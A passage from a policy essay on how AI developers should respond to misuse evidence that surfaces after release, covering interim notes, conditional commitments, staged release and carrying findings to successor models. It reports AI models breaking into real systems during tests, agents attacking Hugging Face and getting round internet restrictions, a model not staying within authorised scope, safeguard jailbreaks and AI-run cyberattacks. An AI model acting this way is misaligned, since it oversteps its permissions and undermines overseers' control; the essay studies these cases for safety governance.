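The obvious objection to interim notes is that developers will publish mistakes, and Anthropic's first account contained two serious ones. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, after more thorough analysis, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

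The other mistake was that Anthropic's first search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the records only while preparing material for an independent review by METR. The first account had therefore missed an incident and dated the earliest one about three months too late. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

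These errors are a reason to write notes more carefully, not to delay them. Anthropic's July account gave the number of runs searched but not the period they covered, one of the questions Casar thought the company had not fully answered. It also interpreted Claude's beliefs without stating a level of confidence. A note that separated facts from interpretation would have needed a smaller correction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the follow-up of 31 August, separated the two better. It called the alignment findings preliminary and listed the questions that could change them, including whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

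Anthropic published an incomplete account of Mythos 5's behaviour a month before it released the model's successor, Mythos 5.1. If it had waited until its September assessment, the public would have learned about that behaviour eight days after the release.

### Alerting people under investigation

Publishing a note too early could alert the people under investigation. A group as adaptable as GTG-20006 would probably change its methods if it read about them. For a slow espionage campaign, a few more weeks of quiet observation may be more useful than an early note.

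The objection that publishing could alert the users under investigation is much weaker once a developer has banned their accounts, because the ban already tells them that someone has noticed. Anthropic could also describe a weakness in its safeguards without naming the people who used it, or wait until it has fixed the weakness. In July it withheld the names of the affected organisations and promised to release only one lightly redacted transcript at first. Where secrecy is essential, a developer could warn governments and other developers immediately and set a date for reviewing whether to publish, so that an open investigation does not become a reason for indefinite silence.

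### Legal exposure

A developer that publishes early also gives critics and regulators more to question it about. Casar sent Anthropic questions eleven days after its July disclosure. When the company replied, he called the answers insufficient, asked again for the logs, and set a deadline of 15 September. One of his questions was whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. A week after his second letter, the company announced a fourth. A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude from this that Anthropic would have been better off saying less.

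Keeping quiet also carries risks, as OpenAI found when Reuters reported the wiki incident first. Several of Casar's questions were about things a good note would contain anyway, such as the period the search covered and what Anthropic still did not know. Developers can also leave out sensitive details and say that they have done so. Anthropic allows itself to remove material from its Risk Reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but must disclose that each removal exists. The same rule would suit interim notes, though it would not eliminate the legal risk, and companies facing lawsuits will probably still publish less than outsiders want.

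### Too many notes

Few people would read a note about every banned account, so a sensible threshold is to publish only when a finding changes a risk rating, exposes a failed safeguard on a model still in use, or gives other developers something to search for. Between April and July 2026 Anthropic had about five findings that might have qualified, or just over one a month: the contractor gap, the contractors' misuse of an API key, the chikungunya research, GTG-20006 and the test incidents.

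At that rate, and at half a page each, about four pages of notes would build up in the six months between Risk Reports, compared with 186 pages for the August report. Each full report would replace the notes before it. The harder problem is that an outside evaluator has to follow many developers. A common format would let evaluators sort the notes by model and type of misuse and read only the relevant ones.

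### An invented example

The developer, models, case and figures in this note are all invented.

| Interim risk note 3 | Fictional Lab, 20 March |
|---|---|
| Coverage date | 12 March. Investigators searched account records from 1 January, but could not search the traffic of customers with zero data retention. |
| Models affected | Heron 4, still on sale. Heron 5, on sale for 20 days by the coverage date, uses the same fraud classifier. |
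| What is known | Fourteen linked accounts used Heron 4 to write messages in which they posed as suppliers and asked companies to change payment details. |
| Confidence | High that the accounts were linked and the messages fraudulent. Moderate that the classifier missed them because each request resembled ordinary invoicing. Low on who was responsible and how much money victims lost. |
| Change in risk | Fraud risk on Heron 4 rises from low to moderate. Heron 5 gets the same provisional rating. Investigators found no cases on it, but it is too new for that to be reassuring. |
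| Action taken | The lab banned the accounts on 9 March and warned two other developers the next day. It is testing a new classifier but has not deployed it. |
| What would change the judgement | The rating returns to low if the new classifier catches at least 90% of the recorded messages and a second search finds no new group. It rises to high if investigators find the same method on Heron 5. |
| Withheld | Victims' names and the wording of the requests. |
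| Replacement | A new note by 20 April, then the full assessment due on 30 June. |

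## Commitments fixed before release that later evidence can trigger

Readers of a good interim note learn what has changed, but the developer still has to decide how to respond. With a conditional commitment, the developer makes that decision before release by promising to take a stated action if stated evidence appears.

Before release, it is easier to decide what evidence should trigger action because nobody depends on the model yet. Afterwards, customers have built products on it, the company earns money from it, and staff have reasons to find the evidence ambiguous. The problem is worse when evidence arrives late, because by the time investigators confirm a case, most of the developer's staff are probably working on the successor, and a finding about the old model can look like a closed matter. If developers set the standard of evidence before they know what the evidence will show, they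 cannot choose it to suit the result.

Conditional promises also place little burden on developers if the condition never arises. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which a company or regulator names a "tripwire capability" related to weapons of mass destruction. Only models with that capability need the additional protections, so developers of less dangerous models avoid the difficulty and expense.

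### The parts of a commitment

A commitment that later evidence can trigger needs seven parts. The table illustrates them with invented figures and Fictional Lab, the invented developer from the interim note example. The lab publishes the commitment on 5 January, the day it releases Heron 4.

| Part | What the developer settles in advance | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The kind of event the promise covers | An organised group uses Heron 4 for payment fraud that the fraud classifier fails to block. |
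| Accepted source | Whose findings count | The lab's investigators, another developer, a bank or the police. An outside report counts once the lab has matched it to account records. |
| Threshold | How much evidence is enough | Ten or more linked accounts, with high confidence that they belong together and that the messages are fraudulent. |
| Deadline | When the clock starts and stops | Ten days from the first report to decide whether the evidence meets the threshold, then 14 days to deploy a classifier that blocks at least 90% of the recorded messages. If the lab has not decided after ten days, it must act as if the evidence were sufficient. |
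| Responsible person | Who has to act, and who can grant an exception | The head of safeguards. Only the board can grant an exception, and the lab must publish it within a week. |
| Default action | What happens if the developer misses the deadline | Customers who have not verified their identity can no longer use the model to write payment requests. |
| Successor | Which later models the promise covers | Every later model with the same fraud classifier, even if investigators have found no case on it. |

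The lab releases Heron 5 on 20 February with the same fraud classifier. On 2 March a bank reports suspicious messages, and on 9 March investigators match them to fourteen Heron 4 accounts, which they ban. The evidence now meets the threshold, 17 days after Heron 5's release, so the lab has until 23 March to deploy a better classifier. On that day its best candidate blocks only 82% of the recorded messages, and the default action takes effect on both models. On 2 April an improved version blocks 93%, and the lab lifts the restriction, which has left honest small firms without help writing invoices for ten days.

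Without the successor clause, the restriction would have covered only Heron 4, and the fraudsters could have moved to Heron 5. Waiting for a case on Heron 5 would have taken too long. If fraud takes 90 days on average to surface, only about 9% of those cases would have been visible by 9 March. The default action is just as important, because if the lab misses its deadline, nobody has to win an argument about what to do next.

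### Triggers in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks already contain many conditional promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve of them and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The conditions mostly concern what a model can do in tests and whether the developer's protections are good enough for it. OpenAI, for instance, promised not to deploy a model that reached its "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A developer can check a condition like that before release, but it has no comparable condition for misuse that comes to light six months later.

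The frameworks do offer a useful model for handling ambiguous evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons on that basis, though it still could not say for certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers that block requests for help with such weapons. Those classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms for the next eleven months, so a commitment also needs someone to check that the promised action covers everything it should.

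When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than that model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, five days after the model's release. The promise was easy to keep because it required a document and did not restrict sales, but it shows that a developer can make a commitment at one release that applies to later models.

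*Deployment Corrections* (2023), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes triggers for events after release. Its example concerns the threat that AI makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has designed a harmless agent using similar capabilities. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to a list of safety-critical users, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. Counting the harmless agent is a good idea because it lets the developer act on a warning sign without waiting for a weapon.

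The example has no deadline, and the framework discusses ways to divide up the authority to act but leaves the choice to each developer. Software could act automatically where people would be too slow, for example to block instructions for a new pathogen. Authority could also be shared, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. Staff should be able to act even when the evidence falls short of a preset threshold, because nobody can foresee every kind of failure. The framework also recommends writing fallback plans into customer contracts, which would make it easier for a developer to restrict a model that other businesses rely on.

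Moving users back to the previous model solves the problem only if that model lacks the weakness. When evidence of misuse arrives late, the previous model may be the one people misused. A developer should therefore check its fallback model against the same evidence before moving users to it.

Tech Policy Press (2024) describes actions milder than withdrawing a model, such as blocking particular users, limiting how often they can use it, and switching off individual features. Developers can keep to a threshold more easily if crossing it triggers one of these actions first, with withdrawal as the last resort. Tech Policy Press judged in December 2024 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Few of these actions are possible with open-weight models, so a commitment on such a model has to take effect before the developer publishes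 the weights.

### Restricted release first

A developer can also begin with a small group of users and give more people access as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this with Mythos, opening it to more organisations in stages while releasing the same model to the public under the name Fable, with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

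Restricted release works as a conditional commitment only if the developer says in advance what evidence would lead it to widen access or narrow it again. Both companies have been clearer about who gets access than about what evidence would change that.

### Setting the waiting period

The simplest condition for wider access is a fixed quiet period, such as 30 days without a confirmed case. But how much 30 quiet days reveal depends heavily on the kind of misuse. The table uses the visible-share formula and assumes that cases begin at a constant rate.

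| Mean delay before a case surfaces | Visible share after 30 days | Expected cases that could still fit a clean record | Days until half of all cases are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 68% | up to 4 | 16 |
| 30 days | 37% | up to 8 | 48 |
| 90 days | 15% | up to 20 | 143 |
| 180 days | 8% | up to 38 | 287 |

A month with few detected cases of misuse is decent evidence about noisy attacks but almost none about patient espionage, which takes longer to detect. A better rule than a fixed waiting period would be to widen access once investigators would be expected to have detected half of all cases of the relevant kind, provided they have found fewer than the threshold. The choice of half is a judgement, and a developer might reasonably choose a higher share for biology and a lower one for spam.

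The visible-share rule also gives developers better incentives than a fixed quiet period, which a developer passes automatically if it does not look for misuse. Under the visible-share rule, slower detection means a longer wait. A developer that cut its mean detection delay from 90 days to 30 could widen access after 48 days instead of 143.

The weak point is the estimate of the delay, because the first cases to surface make detection look faster than it is. A developer that relied on the 18-day average from a model's first 60 days would widen access after 29 days, when about 14% of cases had surfaced. It should instead estimate the delay from older models, or measure how long its investigators take to find realistic planted test cases.

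Rapid growth in cases can also keep the model restricted forever. If cases double every 30 days, as in the earlier calculation, the visible share levels off at about a third, so a rule that requires half would never be met. The developer can avoid this by limiting how fast it adds users.

A clean record among 200 vetted organisations is weak evidence of what anonymous customers would do, however long the developer waits. Each time the developer opens the model to a new kind of user, it should start a new observation period for that group and be ready to withdraw its access.

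### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on access to two Anthropic models, although nobody had agreed in advance on a condition that would trigger them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export control order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

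Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could produce the same results. It argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in describing the problem as minor.

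Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The US Department of Commerce lifted the controls (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*), and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but it had already returned for some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Access is probably easier to restore when the developer already knows who the users are.

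Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The order was a slow and expensive way to handle a disputed finding. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A condition agreed before launch could have named a tester both sides accepted, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and required it to compare the finding with what other public models could already do. If Anthropic's tests were right, the company would have updated its classifier without a suspension, and if they were wrong, the government would have had a stronger case for its order.

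Preparing a default action in advance would also have helped. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not apply it to them alone. A developer that had planned for partial restrictions could at least have kept the models running for customers whose identity it had already checked.

Anthropic has since started work on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after it confirms the severity. This commitment has a trigger and an action, but the trigger depends on Anthropic's own judgment. It also sets no deadline for the protections to work and doesn't mention later models.

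### Rewriting the promise

The main objection to conditional commitments is that developers rewrite them when they start to constrain what the developers can do. Anthropic's pause commitment is the obvious test. Its 2025 policy described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had also written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments.

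Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps two promises to delay a model. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Otherwise it may delay but doesn't have to. Neither promise depends on evidence of misuse.

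Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. The thresholds had also turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some of the protections required at higher levels might also be impossible without government help.

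GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have forced a pause. GovAI's writers at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to a more positive view because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding Anthropic's new transparency measures.

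Critics replied that Anthropic had misrepresented the old promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the commitment had always depended on what competitors did, the policy could have said so directly. The old policy did include an escape clause for that situation, but only in a footnote. GovAI agreed that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. The critics seem right about how most readers would have understood the text, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would have achieved little.

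The timing supports a milder version of the objection, that Anthropic withdrew a promise as its due date approached, though it did not break the promise. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it replaced both thresholds with a single one at the higher level. It also dropped its promise to produce a formal argument, once a model reached the lower level, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic said it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels.

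Concerns about shifting thresholds appear in both *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*. The latter proposes that companies act as if they had written their conditions in about 2020. It argues that AI models have since met or nearly met conditions that people would have chosen then, such as apparently deceptive behaviour, and that companies should pause. The weakness is that someone choosing conditions today already knows which ones have been met. Still, the exercise is a reasonable check on whether a company has become used to things that would once have alarmed it.

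In the rewrite, Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and added regular Risk Reports. It can do both alone and knows what they require. It dropped a commitment to an open-ended pause, which depended on an ambiguous threshold and on what its competitors did. A promise to restrict one function within 14 days of finding ten linked accounts looks much more like the measures Anthropic kept or added.

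Developers could also make promises harder to withdraw. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the policy and must publish the new version, but it can publish on the day the change takes effect. It could instead keep each commitment in force for as long as the model released with it is in service, and apply changes only to later models. Claude models usually stay in service for 12 to 14 months, so a mistaken promise would not bind the company for long. California law already requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, but Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a document separate from the policy.

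### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device manufacturers can make commitments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they cannot later change alone. Manufacturers of devices that use AI want to update their software often, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the agency. Since December 2022, US law has allowed them to include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the results a change must achieve before the manufacturer can introduce it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but a change outside the plan may need a new application.

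The plan sets out when a manufacturer may change a product, whereas a conditional commitment on misuse sets out when a developer must do so. But the same plan covers successive versions of a device, which solves the successor problem, and the manufacturer cannot quietly lower the standard. Manufacturers also benefit because updates reach the market faster.

A similar bargain could appeal to AI developers. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. The two sides could agree on a response plan during that testing, and the government could agree not to intervene as long as the developer met the plan's thresholds and deadlines. Such a plan would be harder to write than one for a medical device, which has a narrow purpose that the FDA can test. A plan for a general-purpose model would probably have to cover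 only a few kinds of serious misuse.

### Holding back the successor

The most demanding commitment would be to delay each new model until enough evidence of misuse of the previous one had surfaced. If misuse takes 90 days on average to come to light, waiting until half of the cases that had occurred were visible would put 143 days between releases. Anthropic would then release two or three Opus models a year instead of about six.

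Such a delay could even increase misuse. Newer models often have better safeguards, so customers would spend longer using models with weaker ones, and competitors would keep releasing. Waiting achieves little if the successor is only slightly more capable and has equally strong safeguards. The case for waiting is much stronger when a new model greatly increases what an attacker could do or has looser safeguards.

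In the second situation, the developer can release the model on time and postpone only the loosening of its safeguards. Fable 5.2, which blocks far fewer cybersecurity requests, appeared 69 days after Fable 5.1. Some or all of that drop may come from fewer false alarms. If misuse takes an average of 90 days to become visible, about 30% of the misuse of Fable 5.1 would have been visible by then, and half would not be visible until about 22 January 2027. If it takes an average of 30 days, about 61% would have been visible, and Anthropic would not have needed to wait. Only Anthropic knows which average is closer for cyberattacks.

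Developers did stop work or hold back models in 2026, but mostly because of how the models themselves had behaved:

| Developer | What it stopped | Reason | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and August | Cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Claude had broken into real systems during tests | Not set in advance; the training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Not set in advance; its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
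| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had got round restrictions on internet access | Confidence that it had additional safeguards in place |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | None announced at the time |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause, and Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the cancelled release. Press accounts disagree about the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to an incident in a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. If OpenAI had published its trigger beforehand, there would have been less room for disagreement.

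These pauses show that developers can stop work quickly, even when it is expensive. Training pauses are easier than product restrictions because no customer loses a service. Developers also base them on evidence from their own logs, which arrives in days or weeks. No developer appears to have publicly delayed a successor to wait for evidence of how customers misused the previous model.

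## Carrying findings from one model generation to the next

Developers release a new model without waiting to learn how people misused the previous one, so much of the evidence arrives after customers have started switching to the new one. Carry-forward means using findings about one model to assess and safeguard later models. It can make late evidence useful if the developer knows which findings still hold for a different model.

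### What transfers and what does not

Findings about the people who misuse a model, or about the systems around it, usually still apply to the next generation, but findings about what the model could not do usually don't.

| Type of finding | Does it apply to the successor? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who misuses the model | Usually | A Russian-origin influence operation returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had already banned it |
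| Whom they target | Usually | GTG-20006 went after Ukraine's government and the makers of military drones, and its interest in them does not depend on a particular model |
| How they organise the work | Usually | GTG-1002's operators let AI agents carry out most stages of an attack |
| A gap in monitoring | Until someone closes it | The classifiers missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms were missing for every model that contractors used there |
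| A way round a safeguard | Only a test can tell | A successor with the same classifier probably shares the weakness |
| A limit on the model's ability | No | The bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, but might get more from a stronger model |
| A clean record | No | On release day, nobody outside the company has had time to misuse the successor |

Findings that a model enabled harm carry over to later models better than findings that it did not. A more capable successor could probably give at least as much help with the same harm unless the developer has improved the safeguards, and it might enable harm that people failed to do with the earlier model.

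Developers also can't assume that a newer model is better at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of single harmful requests in seven languages. Without the instructions and extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to about 5.3% of the requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and most of the gap with recent models came from questions about illegal drugs. With the instructions used on Claude's website, the two models did almost equally well. But customers who build on the API write their own instructions, so Fable 5.1 might not refuse a request that Fable 5 refused.

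### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that spanned several generations of its models. Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each user had done, and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

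They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

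The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The increase reflected a shift towards work inside networks that users had already broken into. Attempts to identify valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so it did not explain the increase. Only 54 of the 832 users asked for help moving from one machine to another within a victim's network, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

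Anthropic released new models on seven dates during the study, yet the most common techniques changed little. That supports carrying findings about methods forward to new models. The rise in risk scores is a reason not to carry forward findings about limits, because by the second half of the study more users with low or moderate skill were asking for help with live attacks.

The study also shows that a record of misuse needs to contain more than a list of techniques. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Its operators stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entries for this, so a list of techniques would have omitted the most important fact about the case.

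According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic responded by expanding its classifiers and its probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, to catch the techniques associated with high scores. It also began developing ways to detect attacks that an AI runs over many steps. On its most capable models, Anthropic introduced real-time blocks on clearly prohibited work such as developing ransomware, and it now uses a verification programme for riskier tasks that defenders also perform. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the findings "helped inform" its safeguards.

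### How far the rise in risk can be trusted

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%, which would be between six and seven times its standard error if the two halves had equal numbers of accounts. The main uncertainty is whether the rise reflects which accounts Anthropic caught.

In the first half there was about one account at medium risk or above for every two at low risk. In the second half there were about 1.3 for every low-risk account. If the true mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. An improvement that large is possible, because Anthropic upgraded its detection after GTG-1002, early in the second half. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

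Changes to Anthropic's safety classifiers could also have affected the scores, which draw partly on them. A classifier that recognised more harmful activity might have given an account a higher score than an earlier account that behaved the same way. Rescoring the first-half accounts with the newest classifiers would show how much this matters.

The study also covers only Claude users' accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. The study is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic's detected cases changed, but weaker evidence about attackers in general.

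### The spread of the GTG-1002 method

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report provides the clearest example of a method outlasting a model. Anthropic found that the method it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. AI agents scanned for targets' weaknesses, broke in and stole data, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anyone can now download software that provides much of the same structure.

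Anthropic released new models on eleven dates between its detection of GTG-1002 and that report. Evaluators who treated the campaign as a problem with one version of Claude would have missed its main lesson.

The finding does not show how common the method is. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so "every class" means that some state groups, some criminals and some individuals worked this way. Most users in the 832-account study were still preparing attacks, and 67% of them used Claude to write malware. That study ended in March 2026, and the method may have become more common since.

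OpenAI had a more conservative view in October 2025, a month before Anthropic made GTG-1002 public. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and found that they repeatedly added AI to their existing ways of working. It found no evidence that they had adopted new tactics or that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports a similar finding for influence operations. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the accounts seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

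If OpenAI is right, findings carry forward fairly easily, because a new model takes over the same tasks in a familiar operation. The autonomous attacks are harder to explain this way, since AI agents did work that people used to do. Even so, all 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study matched existing ATT&CK categories, and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters ran an extortion business much like those that existed before AI. The main change was that the attacks were faster and needed less human labour. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

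The two views are therefore compatible. Goals and techniques carry over from one model to the next, but a developer has to measure again how fast an attack can go and how many people it needs. OpenAI's finding that its models added no novel capability also describes a limit that can change between models. It was reasonable evidence about the models of 2025, but it is weak evidence about the much more capable ones that OpenAI released in 2026.

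### A procedure for carrying findings forward

The threat intelligence process that Anthropic describes ends with improving safeguards and sharing findings. It does not include a test of the next model or a note in that model's system card. A developer could add both with a four-step procedure.

Investigators should file misuse cases by threat model, such as "state-backed espionage", so that the cases come up whenever anyone assesses that risk for a new model. People will stop looking at a case filed under "Opus 4.6" when that model retires. Guru and colleagues grouped their cases by technique and risk, which is why their results were still useful in June 2026, when the average ban was eight or nine months old. The record should still include the model version and the dates, because the developer needs them to estimate how long misuse takes to surface.

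The developer should turn a case of misuse into a test for the new model. The test should measure how much of the task the model can do without safeguards, and separately whether the safeguards catch the misuse. The developer should run the same test on the model that people misused, for comparison. It should also keep some cases out of its classifiers' training data, or a good result may only show that the classifiers have seen the examples before.

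The test should also include harmless requests that resemble misuse. Anthropic has already sampled cyber-related requests sent to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to find out how often Fable 5.1's classifiers would block purely defensive work. It could test confirmed misuse in the same way.

Developers should update the safeguards on every model in service. The real-time cyber blocks that followed the 832-account study covered Anthropic's most capable models, but many older models were still in service. Developers should start with older models that newer products still use. They should also check every place where a model runs, including platforms like the ones Anthropic's contractors used.

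Developers should use the next system card to report what they did about each misuse case. A few lines per case would be enough to describe the threat model, the test results on the old and new models, and the change to the safeguards, or to note that the case arrived too late to test. Outsiders could then tell whether a known problem had been fixed or had merely been found in an older model.

### The procedure applied to GTG-20006

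The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 is a good example because it rebuilt its hacking tools whenever a security product detected them, and that cycle does not depend on a particular version of Claude. People stepped in mainly to refine the AI agents' instructions. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each of its cyber cases. The table shows what the full procedure could look like.

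| Step | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|
| Record | File the case under state-backed espionage. Describe the cycle of checking and rebuilding, the targets, the versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus involved, and the date of the first known use. |
| Test | In a sealed environment, give the new model a harmless program that a mock security scanner rejects, and ask it to keep altering the program until the scanner accepts it. Record whether the model refuses, how soon the classifiers react, and how much human help the model needs when they are off. Repeat the test on the versions the group used. |
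| Test for false alarms | Ask for help on behalf of a software company whose legitimate program a scanner has rejected by mistake. |
| Update | Search for the same cycle in the traffic of every model in service, beginning with Opus 4.8, which answers requests that Fable's classifiers have flagged. |
| Report | State in the next system card how the old and new models did on the test, what changed in the safeguards, and which traffic Anthropic could not search because it keeps no records. |

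Anthropic knew about the group by 31 July 2026, so the first release that could have included this test was Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Its system card came out nine days before the threat report, so Anthropic would have had to describe the case in general terms to protect its investigation. It could have named the group when it released Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

The test would not show whether the group had moved to another company's model, or whether hotel networks were any safer. Past cases are also a poor guide to new kinds of attack, since no collection of them would have included GTG-1002 before September 2025. Developers would still need experts to imagine misuse that nobody has tried.

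The procedure also requires developers to keep some evidence for longer than the 30 days Anthropic planned to keep most of Fable 5's business traffic. To protect privacy, Anthropic could keep only records of confirmed misuse for several years, remove victims' details and let only a few staff read the records.

### How small changes add up

A system card usually compares a new model with recent ones, so most of its conclusions are about what has changed since those models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported "modest capability gains" in biology over Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and found that the model fell short of the threshold for helping to create new types of chemical or biological weapon. For cybersecurity, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers but said it was getting closer to the upper one, in which a model can conduct operations entirely on its own and develop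 new forms of attack.

The table compares three models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and on two tests of hacking ability. In one test, a model gets 250 attempts to turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. In the other, it must find and exploit a flaw in up-to-date open-source software.

| Model | Release date | Anthropic's capability index | Firefox: working attacks out of 250 | Open-source software: targets with the top score |
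|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 159.46 | 221 | 13 |
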